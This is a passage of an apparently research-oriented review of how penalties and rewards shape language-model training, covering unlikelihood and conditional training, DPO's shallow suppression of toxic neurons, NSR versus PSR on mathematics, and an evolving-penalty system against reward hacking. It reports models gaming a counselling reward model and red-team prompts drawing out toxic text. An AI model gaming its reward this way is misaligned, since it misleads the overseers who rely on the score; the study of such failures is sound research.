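These results suggest that specifying a replacement helps, but the comparison is confounded because the contrastive loss covered only a limited number of recent tokens, whereas the token-level penalty covered all the previous ones. The contrastive loss also had drawbacks. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 26 to 64 on short passages, and the model reused single words less often than people do.

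Sequence-level training used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate because, at the normal rate, the model produced long runs of the same token. The penalty on repeated phrases had led to a cruder kind of repetition, much as the first view predicts.

At the lower rate, however, the models learned to avoid repetition in general, not just the particular phrases that had been penalised. The rule covered any repeated phrase, whatever its words. Repetition fell by almost three-quarters when the models in the table continued passages they had not seen in training, where any loops would contain different words from the penalised ones.

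### Toxic text and personal data

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied penalties from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to prevent toxic text, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data. Besides ordinary training, they compared five methods:

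- Filtering removed the worst documents.
- Conditional training put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each segment, and the researchers later asked the model for text that followed the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training rewarded the tokens of good segments and penalised those of bad ones.
- Two other methods gave better segments more weight.

Conditional training gave the best results overall. It reduced the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and on most tests the model stayed about as capable as one with ordinary training. Another language model then searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, over ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best. But on toxicity, the model trained with unlikelihood resisted these prompts much better than any other. It also did well on a fixed set of difficult prompts.

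The model's resistance to adversarial prompts is hard to reconcile with narrow suppression, since such prompts are designed to find whatever a penalty missed. However, the model did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test of comprehension. Part of its resistance may have come from general damage, because a model that writes poorly may also write fewer convincing insults.

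The results for personal information were the reverse. Unlikelihood training left the model's comprehension intact but reduced leaks only slightly, and this model was the least resistant to adversarial prompts. The difference may depend on what replaces a penalized word. Many alternatives to a swear word are harmless, but the most likely alternative to a name is another name, which the scorer also counts as personal information. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the third premise holds for only some kinds of bad output.

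Conditional training also poses a problem for the first view. It never penalises bad text, but teaches the model to write toxic sentences after a "bad" marker. The ability survives by design, yet this method worked best. A tendency can therefore survive training without penalties, and it need not matter much in ordinary use. Korbak and colleagues report that later work on Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the training data.

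The same study also suggests that timing matters. When the researchers began with ordinary training and used conditional training only for the last tenth, the model was much easier to provoke. It leaked as much personal information after one round of adversarial prompts as the model trained with markers throughout did after ten. Late conditional training had left more of the old behaviour in place, although it contained no penalties.

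### How DPO lowers toxicity inside the network

The fourth premise is about the model's internal mechanisms, which researchers have looked for directly. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. Each of its layers contains thousands of neurons. When certain patterns appear in the text so far, a neuron activates and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

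Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. They then looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's, and found that many of these promoted insults and swear words.

Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the vectors of the toxic neurons had barely changed. Small changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that these neurons activated less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic capabilities without removing them. A small edit that made a few of the neurons easier to activate brought the score back up to 0.458.

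Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models and found this explanation incomplete. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activity, this change alone should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed alone | Share of DPO's effect |
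|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons moved away from the toxic direction, while the others moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity in GPT-2 medium and Mistral fell further than under DPO, to about 0.14 in both.

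Yang and colleagues infer that harmful capabilities are "thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. Their measurements of the shifts make this plausible, but they did not disturb the trained models to see whether toxicity returned. The direct evidence that it can return quickly comes from Lee and colleagues, who edited a single small model.

This change was shallow, but it reduced toxicity on prompts very different from the Wikipedia sentences used in training. The DPO studies therefore support the claim that the tendency survives, but not the claim that training blocks only particular outputs.

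It is also unclear whether penalties caused the shallowness. DPO uses rewards as well as penalties, and it discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Both groups suspect that this restraint made the changes so small and widely spread. Training with rewards alone under the same restraint might leave just as much of the tendency intact, but neither study tested this.

### Why one list of penalties kept growing

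If models respond to penalties by replacing one bad habit with another, developers who penalise each new habit will never finish. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that comes close to testing this. The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reply to people in counselling conversations, and a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences scored the replies. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could add one to a list. A third model checked every reply against the list and subtracted 0.5 from its score for each habit it found. The system dropped a habit from the list if no sampled reply showed it during a whole step.

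The system added 20 penalties over 200 steps. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, and the system retired their penalties. The most common habits declined but persisted at low rates until the end, so their penalties stayed. Baldo and colleagues say this is why the list of penalties tended to grow.

But persistence can lengthen the list only if the system keeps adding new penalties, and it did. It added 11 in the first hundred steps and 9 in the second, including 6 in the last fifty. Several of the later penalties look like variants of earlier ones. Five of the 20, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern long, unrequested explanations. Two others, added at steps 167 and 182, concern unnecessary reassurance.

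The variants could be nearest unblocked strategies, meaning that the model learned to avoid one kind of lecture and moved on to another. Or the second language model may have kept describing what was left of a single habit in new words, even though a further check was supposed to reject duplicates. To tell which happened, we would need to know how common each habit was before the penalties on similar habits began.

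In a comparison run without penalties, the model's replies ended up showing more than four of the 20 habits on average, about three times as many as at the start. With penalties, the average was below two. The reward model was therefore encouraging many of these habits anyway, and penalties on other habits cannot have been their main cause. But these figures are averages over all 20 habits, so some of the later variants may still have been substitutes.

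The study supports the first premise more clearly. Without penalties, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With penalties, the share rose in the same way until step 47, when the system added a penalty that explicitly covered this opening and gave "Okay, so" as an example. The five penalties it had already added did not stop "Okay" from spreading.

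Retraining the reward model didn't end the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the listed habits to the original 30,000. A model trained on the new reward model's scores still got worse on an outside test of counselling, and the system now found mostly different habits. This fits the idea that a flawed reward keeps producing new faults, but we would not expect mostly different habits if the model always moved to the nearest substitute.

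The penalties still helped. On the outside test, which runs from 1 to 6, the model with penalties finished at 3.80 and the model without them at 3.37. In a second experiment on creative writing, the model with penalties scored 60.5 out of 100 and the model without them scored 54.8. By then, the model without penalties was putting the word "galactic" into almost all of its stories, whatever the prompt.

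The second premise doesn't really apply to this system, because training scores each reply relative to the average of 16 replies to the same message, as GRPO does. If half of them show a penalised habit, the replies with it score 0.25 below the average and those without it score 0.25 above, so the penalty also rewards the alternatives. If all 16 show the habit, the penalty has no effect.

### A penalty that affected valid outputs too

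In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev reported a case in which a penalty affected much more than the outputs it was meant for. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. An output is invalid if software cannot convert it into a diagram, for example because of a missing bracket. Valid diagrams received a score for quality, while invalid outputs received zero in some runs and a negative score in others.

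The researchers compared 48 combinations of model, reward and other settings on 105 process descriptions. Some of the trained models collapsed, producing nearly the same low-quality diagram for every description. The negative score for invalid outputs made collapse less likely for Qwen but had no measurable effect on Llama.

A ban on malformed files doesn't require variety among valid ones, so this is evidence against the idea that a penalty affects only what it targets. Rombach and colleagues say the penalty implicitly preserves diversity. It might do so because training compares each output's score with the group average. Suppose the model writes four outputs, three of them valid with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the invalid one scores 0, the average is 0.45, and training makes the 0.4 diagram slightly less likely. If the invalid one scores −1, the average is 0.2, and training makes all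 three valid diagrams more likely. The penalty thus protects valid outputs that are not the best in their group, which should make it harder for one template to dominate.

This would also explain why the penalty could matter for one model and not another. A group with no invalid outputs gets the same update under either rule, so the penalty can only affect a model that still produces them. Rombach and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose the penalty based on how often the starting model produces valid output.

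## The view that penalties alone can improve a model broadly

People who hold either view agree that a penalty moves probability to outputs the model already found likely. Those who hold the second view are more hopeful about penalties because a model that has learned a great deal from its training text often gives some probability to a good answer even when its most likely answer is bad. Removing the bad answer may then be enough, without anyone having to supply a good one.

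A model spreads its probability unevenly over wrong solutions, so penalizing a few of them can remove most of its errors. For example, the answer to a problem from the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 999 of the possible answers are wrong. If a model gives 90 percent of its probability to three of those, penalties on these three remove most of its errors. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) sets out an intuitive reason to doubt that penalties alone can improve a model broadly. A hard problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones, so ruling out one wrong solution should teach a model very little. This reasoning is based on the number of wrong solutions, not on how likely the model is to give each one.

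### Training on mistakes only

Zhu and colleagues tested the view by comparing PSR, which trains only on correct answers, with NSR, which trains only on wrong ones. They trained three models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight answers per problem. For comparison, they trained the models with GRPO and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict the score and reinforces answers that score higher than predicted.

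PSR and NSR each discard part of the data. Before training, 63 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the test problems were correct. NSR learns only from incorrect answers, so if the training problems were about as hard for the model, it used only about three answers in every eight. The researchers also had to switch off the usual normalisation of scores because it would have reduced every remaining score to zero.

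The comparison has two small caveats. All four methods included a tiny bonus for entropy, so NSR was not strictly penalties alone. PPO and GRPO also had a term that kept the model close to its starting point. Zhu and colleagues left this term out of PSR and NSR because both did better without it.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, on new MATH problems and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

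| Training | MATH pass@1 | AIME pass@1 | AMC pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@256 | AMC pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 | 53.3 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 | 50.0 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 8.5 | 62.0 | 96.3 | 43.3 | 97.5 |

On MATH, NSR raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without rewarding any answers, compared with 13.1 points for GRPO. PSR raised it by 10.9 points but made the model less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts. Even with four attempts per problem, the PSR model solved fewer problems than the base model (81.6 percent against 83.7).

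On MATH, NSR's gain over the base model shrinks from 12.5 points with one attempt to 1.7 with eight and 0.1 with 64, and there is no gain at 128 or 256. The paper's abstract therefore somewhat overstates the MATH results in claiming that NSR improves on the base model across the whole range of k up to 256. NSR made correct answers more frequent, but the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts stayed about the same.

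On AIME 2025, NSR appears to have extended the model's reach, but the competition has only 30 problems. The pass@256 figures correspond to 16 problems solved with NSR, 15 with GRPO, 14 with the base model and 13 with PSR. Lucky guesses also matter, since 256 random guesses from 0 to 999 would include the answer to any given problem about 23 percent of the time. The gap at 32 attempts is harder to dismiss, with NSR at 34.6 percent, GRPO at 32.8, the base model at 26.5 and PSR at 25.7. Memorised solutions could explain some of the gains on MATH, which dates from 2021, but not those on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released.

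PSR scored highest of all the methods in the table on both competitions when models had a single attempt. It led NSR by less than two points each time, but this still counts against any claim that penalties are simply better.

The model's entropy on test problems fell sharply under PSR and stayed close to the base model's under NSR. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same pattern, although its penalty-only model did no better than one trained on both signals. It also found that answers became shorter with rewards and longer with penalties. Its explanation is that rewards favour the most efficient route to a correct answer, while penalties lower the probability of wrong steps without favouring short answers, so the model can try longer chains of reasoning.

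### Qwen3 and Llama

In thinking mode, Qwen3-4B writes out long working before it answers, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. Zhu and colleagues trained it in non-thinking mode, with a prompt in which the space for working was already closed and empty. According to an online summary of their published paper, NSR raised pass@1 from about 80 percent to 94 percent, almost the 94.5 percent it reached in thinking mode. PSR did not bring out the ability the model shows in thinking mode.

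Qwen's developers had already trained the model to reason at length, and penalties on wrong answers were enough to recover nearly all of the benefit of that training in a mode where the model didn't normally show it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* observed longer answers, which suggests how this could happen. If short answers are wrong more often than long ones, penalties apply mostly to short answers and make longer ones more likely.

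With exact gradients, rewards would have favoured longer answers just as much. But in practice, PSR also includes some imitation of the model's own recent answers. When a model is right 80 percent of the time without thinking mode, those answers are mostly short and correct. This imitation may have held PSR back, though the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

By contrast, the same summary reports, without figures, that every reinforcement learning method made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse and that NSR did the least damage. The paper's abstract names all three models and says that NSR consistently improves on the base model. If the summary is accurate, that can be true only of the two Qwen models. NSR doing the least damage is weak evidence for penalties, because a method that changed the model less would do less damage regardless of what it taught.

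The usual explanation for the difference is the model prior, meaning the probabilities the model gave its answers before training. If Llama's second and third most likely answers are also wrong, removing the first helps little. Zhu and colleagues say they concentrated on Qwen because of its strong reasoning abilities. A weak prior could also explain why, in *Mirage or Method?*, penalties did worse than rewards on the logic tasks.

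### Why confident tokens barely change

Zhu and colleagues attribute NSR's success to three properties of its updates. The updates barely change the probabilities of tokens that the model is confident about, they move probability in proportion to the model's prior, and they stop once the model stops making mistakes.

The arithmetic of a single update supports the claim about confident tokens. If a token has a probability of 99 percent, a plain penalty lowers its logit by only 1 percent of the step size. Wrong solutions contain many such tokens, because grammar and standard notation make much of the text predictable. Zhu and colleagues argue that this lets NSR correct mistakes without erasing what the model had already learned.

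However, the same factor makes confident mistakes slow to correct. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a step size of 1, six penalties lower a wrong token's probability from 90 percent to below 50 percent, but a token that starts at 99 percent needs more than 50 penalties.

A second kind of protection appears when the updates are averaged over many samples. Suppose a token has probability p at a given position in an answer, and the finished answer has probability q of being correct, or q′ if the model picks this token. With fresh samples, NSR changes the token's logit by an average of ηp(q′ − q). A word such as "therefore" may appear in hundreds of wrong solutions, but if choosing it doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, q′ equals q and the average change is zero. A correct step raises the chance of a correct answer, so its logit rises on average, even though NSR penalises it every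 time it appears in a wrong one.

This average may not accurately describe what happens with eight answers per problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that during GRPO training the likelihood of correct answers sometimes rose only marginally or even fell, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. Since this can happen even though GRPO directly rewards correct answers, there is little guarantee that the probability NSR removes goes to correct ones.

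### Why the model prior matters

The second property is that plausible alternatives gain more than implausible ones, which follows from softmax arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues contrast this property with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's answers varied by directly rewarding a wider spread of probability.

In the earlier four-token example, penalising A raised the logits of B, C and D by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, amounts equal to their probabilities. An entropy bonus of the same step size also lowers A, but it raises B by only 0.02, C by 0.11 and D by 0.09. The bonus therefore favours unlikely tokens, most of which are unlikely for good reason. It also does not depend on correctness, so it would lower A even if A were correct.

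This explains why the variety that NSR preserves is more useful than variety for its own sake, but not why NSR preserved variety and PSR didn't, because the average update is the same for both. That update also raises the logits of common correct answers more than those of rare ones. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and everything else is wrong. The formula gives average logit changes of +0.18 for the common answer and +0.06 for the rare one, so the gap between their logits widens whether training uses rewards or penalties.

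### Why NSR stops updating

The two methods differ in when they stop updating the model. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, NSR makes no updates and PSR makes eight.

Suppose a model has two equally good ways to solve a problem and uses each half the time. When the model samples one of them under PSR, a step size of 1 raises that solution's probability from 50 to 73 percent, which makes the model more likely to sample it again. Over many training runs, the two solutions would gain equally often, but in any single run one tends to take over by chance. Under NSR, both stay at 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this, since the share of training problems on which the model got every answer right was highest under PSR and lowest under NSR.

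Still, the stopping rule cannot fully explain the difference between PSR and NSR. GRPO also makes no updates when all the answers to a problem are correct, yet its pass@256 on MATH fell by 1.4 points. PSR's fell by much more, 5.7 points, so the stopping rule may account for most of the difference and rewards on partly solved problems for the rest.

The rule also failed to keep NSR stable. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued NSR for hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that NSR's way of preserving prior knowledge may not be enough over long training, and suggest using NSR as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

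One possible cause is that penalties become rare as the model learns to solve the easy problems, so more and more of the updates come from hard problems, where penalties mostly shift probability from one wrong answer to another. A problem that the model solves nine times in ten produces fewer than one penalty per group of eight attempts on average, while a problem that it never solves produces eight.

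### Weighted-REINFORCE

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps a small reward, scoring a correct answer +0.1 and a wrong one −1. Its loss adds the NSR loss to λ times the PSR loss, with λ = 0.1. The method becomes ordinary REINFORCE at λ = 1 and NSR at λ = 0.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Weighted-REINFORCE matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH, at 76.6 percent, and kept pass@256 at 96.7 percent. On AIME 2025, its pass@1 was 10.6 percent, and it solved 17 of the 30 problems in 256 attempts, one more than NSR. On AMC23, its pass@1 was 62.0 percent, but its pass@256 was 97.5 percent because it missed one problem that NSR and the base model both solved. Unlike NSR's, its performance did not decline during long training.

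The differences from NSR are small, and the improvement in stability is probably the more important result. The added stability may come from the imitation step that separates PSR from NSR. Weighted-REINFORCE is equivalent to NSR at 1.1 times its strength, plus a tenth of that imitation step. The imitation may keep the model close to answers it has recently written while the penalties push it away from mistakes.

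Weighted-REINFORCE can also be described as a choice of baseline. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, it corresponds to a baseline of 0.91, well above the share of problems that the model was solving. Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline below that share, but their advice is for old samples. They conclude that training can safely use both signals when the samples are fresh, as Zhu and colleagues' nearly were.

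Zhu and colleagues recommend Weighted-REINFORCE for models with a strong prior, such as Qwen's. They used only one value of λ in these experiments, so the best balance for a weaker model could be quite different.

### Better at a skill, or different in disposition

"Broadly" can mean either transfer within a skill or a change of disposition. In transfer within a skill, a model gets better at unseen problems of the kind it was trained on. In a change of disposition, it behaves differently across many kinds of task, including those that no checker scored.

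Suppose a model trained with the penalties Zhu and colleagues used later helps someone with a tax return. If it makes fewer arithmetic errors, the skill has transferred. If it also becomes more likely to reply "I don't know" when it can't answer a question about a tax rule, training has changed its disposition, because the training on mathematics problems neither rewarded nor penalised such replies.

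The experiments demonstrate only the first. The model improved on new problems from the same dataset and on two competitions, one of them much harder than the training problems. A model that had only learned to avoid the particular wrong answers in its training data would not do better on AIME 2025. The model also kept the variety of its answers, so in that respect the training did not damage its mathematical skill. But every test was in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues did not measure honesty, carefulness in other subjects or performance on unrelated tasks, or check how easily the old mistakes would return.

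Mathematics is also unusually favourable to penalties. The checker marks every wrong final answer as wrong, so a model can escape the penalty only by reaching the correct answer, though its reasoning may still be faulty. By contrast, a penalty on a flattering phrase covers only a small part of the behaviour that developers want to remove, and many of the alternatives are just as flattering. The results on mathematics are therefore compatible with the cases of substitution described earlier. In both, probability moves to the most likely output that escapes the penalty, which in mathematics is usually right.

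To train a disposition such as honesty with penalties alone, developers would need a checker that recognises dishonesty in almost any form. They would also need a model that already gives honest answers fairly often, so that the probability removed from dishonest answers can move to honest ones.

### Refining what a model already knows

Zhu and colleagues say that NSR refines the model's existing knowledge and doesn't introduce entirely new behaviours. Whether this supports the second view depends on how much a model could do before training.

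Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode performed about 14 points below what the model could achieve, and penalties closed nearly all of the gap. The text a chatbot learned from likewise contains examples of many behaviours that developers want, such as admitting mistakes, disagreeing politely and declining to help with crimes. If a chatbot flatters users because flattery has become slightly more likely than candour, penalties need only make flattery the less likely of the two, and refinement of this kind could change a great deal of its behaviour.

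Penalties alone are limited when the better behaviour is very rare. The average change in an output's logit is proportional to its probability, so an output that a model produces once in a million attempts gains almost nothing from each penalty on other outputs. It can still become common if training removes every more likely alternative, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that NSR would start to damage the model first. Llama's decline may be a milder case of the same problem.

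Rewards have this limit too. The average update is the same for PSR, and in on-policy training a reward can apply only to an answer the model has already written. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) raises the question of whether RLVR as a whole gives models new reasoning abilities or mainly makes them better at selecting among behaviours they already have. *AGPO* takes the second view, that RLVR makes correct reasoning paths more likely without generating new ones. If that is right, developers need outside examples, such as solutions written by people or by a stronger model, to teach a model something it almost never does.

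Zhu and colleagues' explanation also doesn't establish that penalties alone can improve a model broadly. The three properties they identify all concern probabilities on the training prompts. These properties explain how a model could stop making a mistake on one of the 7,500 training problems and find a better answer there. The model's improvement on AIME 2025 must come from parameters that both sets of problems share, and the token-level analysis doesn't determine how far that sharing extends. The analysis is equally consistent with a model that improved only at competition mathematics and with one that became more careful in everything it wrote.

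## The view that rewarded examples do the teaching

The third view is that a model learns mostly from rewarded examples. Penalties can only redistribute probability the model already assigns, so people who hold this view expect penalties to work where good answers are already common and to make the model drift where good answers are rare.

### Why rare successes favour rewards

On fresh samples, reward-only and penalty-only training have the same average update. This raises an objection to the view that rewarded examples do the teaching, but one method could still teach more than the other because the same average can come with very different amounts of noise.

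Suppose a model gives the only correct answer 1 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time. With a step size of 1, reward-only and penalty-only training both lower that wrong answer's logit by an average of 0.002 per sample. Under reward-only training, the logit falls by 0.2 when the model samples the correct answer and otherwise stays the same, which gives a standard deviation of 0.02. Under penalty-only training, the logit falls by 0.8 when the model samples that particular wrong answer and rises by 0.2 when it samples a different wrong one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4, 20 times as large.

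If 99 percent of the model's answers are correct, the rewards are the noisy signal instead. We should therefore expect rewards to work better on tasks where a model rarely succeeds, and penalties on tasks where it rarely fails.

### Mathematics and logic puzzles

*Mirage or Method?* reports a test of this on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on mathematics problems or logic puzzles, using PSR, NSR or DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both signals. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and SynLogic, a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle.

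| Model and test | Before training | NSR | PSR | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Penalties alone taught the models nothing about the puzzles, but they helped a great deal once the models also had rewarded examples to learn from. DAPO outscored PSR on the puzzles, by 18 points for Qwen.

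The researchers explain the pattern by how well a model's abilities match a task, which they measure with pass@k. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet on MATH-500 Llama did slightly better with NSR than with PSR. Llama could already solve a third of those problems, while neither model could solve more than a few percent of the puzzles. Penalties may therefore need only a moderate success rate to work.

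Qwen's gains in mathematics are also weaker evidence for penalties than they seem, because almost any training brought out some of what Qwen already knew. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 score to 57.5 percent. Entropy minimisation, which makes a model more confident in its answers without checking them, raised the score to 70.8 percent, more than NSR did. It had no effect on SynLogic.

### Training on correct answers alone

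In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how well models learn from rewards alone. Their method, RAFT++, trains only on correct answers, with clipping and a correction for samples generated by a slightly earlier version of the model. They compared it with GRPO, which also penalizes wrong answers. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.1 percent with RAFT++ and 56.3 percent with GRPO. Llama 3.2 3B scored 27.6 percent with RAFT++ and 28.4 percent with GRPO.

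Plain REINFORCE, with scores of +1 and −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models, scoring 53.9 and 24.2 percent, so adding penalties can make rewards less effective. Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause by removing different groups of answers from the Llama training. Removing questions on which every sampled answer was wrong helped most, and removing those on which every answer was right did little. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring the all-wrong questions. This fits the noise calculation, because those questions produce many penalties and no successes.

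RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but then its entropy fell, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Rewards were only part of the cause. When the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent on Llama, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training, because the original limit had restricted how much rewards could raise the probability of rare tokens.

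### Learning what a model rarely does

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a model needs. The researchers trained small models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed a few times, a hammer becomes the better choice. They controlled how often this switch appeared in the training games, then trained the models further with GRPO.

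When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced the models' small initial probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Runs were more likely to learn the switch when more groups were expected to include at least one attempt that used the hammer and won. With about 35 such groups expected, a run had an even chance of learning it.

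When a run succeeded, the model usually learned to switch tools for all nine rules tested. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule for which the model had never tried the alternative during training. The effects of rewards can therefore spread well beyond the rewarded actions. However, GRPO ignores groups in which every attempt fails, so the model couldn't learn from failures alone, and the experiment doesn't show what penalty-only training would have done.

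When a model rarely succeeds, developers can supply correct answers from outside. The standard fine-tuning loss, −log p, raises a rare token's logit by almost the full step size η. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares this with a loss of −p, which moves the logit by only ηp(1 − p), the same as the average update from on-policy reward. The −p loss worked better where the model's prior was strong, and −log p where it was weak. Penalties have no equivalent, since penalising a mistake supplied from outside doesn't specify the right answer.

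In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct solutions from a stronger model. After five passes through the data, the fine-tuned model scored 80.4 percent on MATH-500. Training it on 53,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions then raised the score to 83.1 percent. The incorrect solutions probably account for most of this gain, because further passes through the correct solutions alone had stopped helping.

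Outside examples don't always help, though. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already trained with reinforcement learning, a much larger model's correct solutions to problems it usually failed. The smaller model did no better on AIME 2024 than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

### Three models trained on one signal

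In *Rethinking Sample Polarity*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues trained three models with rewards alone and with penalties alone, for 300 steps each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been pretrained on a lot of mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base was a general model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had been fine-tuned on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
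| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Guessed answers without reasoning | Wrote garbled text |

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to training that repeatedly moved probability from likely tokens to others, until irrelevant tokens became common. When trained with rewards only, the same model wrote shorter and shorter answers until it gave only a final number.

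The distilled model is hard to explain on this view, because a strong prior was evidently not enough for penalties to work. The model was already good at mathematics, scoring 55 percent on AIME 2024 in Mu and colleagues' tests, so penalties should have had plenty of correct answers to move probability to.

The researchers also measured how much the models reused earlier text and how much they wrote new text, by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. "Sharpening" is the share of n-grams in a new answer that had appeared in earlier correct answers, and "discovery" is the share that had not appeared in any earlier answer. If each word is a token, "so x equals four" contains two three-token sequences. If an earlier correct answer contained "so x equals" and no earlier answer contained "x equals four", both measures are 50 percent.

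Rewards alone produced the most sharpening, penalties alone produced the most discovery, and DAPO fell in between. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that penalties help a model find new ways to reason. But text can be new without containing new reasoning, and even garbled text would score very highly on discovery.

### How sampling can cause a collapse

Some collapses may come from the way developers sample answers. To avoid nonsense, many systems never sample the least likely tokens, a practice called truncation. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) shows that truncation changes the effect of penalties.

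In the earlier four-token example, penalising every sampled token has no effect on average if sampling is exact, without truncation. But if truncation prevents D from being sampled, each penalty on another token raises D's logit, by 0.05 at first, and no penalty lowers it. Penalties therefore keep raising the probability of the tokens that truncation was meant to exclude, and the rise speeds up as those tokens become more probable.

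The researchers tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model by changing how training treated answers that exceeded the length limit. Under truncated sampling, counting these answers as failures raised entropy, while leaving them out of the update lowered it. Under exact sampling, the two rules gave indistinguishable results. In 100-step runs, balancing rewards and penalties only delayed an explosion in entropy, whereas exact sampling avoided it.

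Wang, Steeves and Liu didn't test penalty-only training, but it should be especially vulnerable because nothing offsets the penalties. Tang and colleagues don't mention truncation, so it may not explain their garbled text. They did find a related problem, in which penalties widened a small gap between the probabilities computed by the software that sampled answers and the software that trained the model.

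### The balance between rewards and penalties

Tang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both signals, multiplying either the rewards or the penalties by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered more than their sizes, as doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. More weight on rewards made training scores rise faster but made the model's answers less varied. The model did best on validation problems when penalties had twice the weight of rewards.

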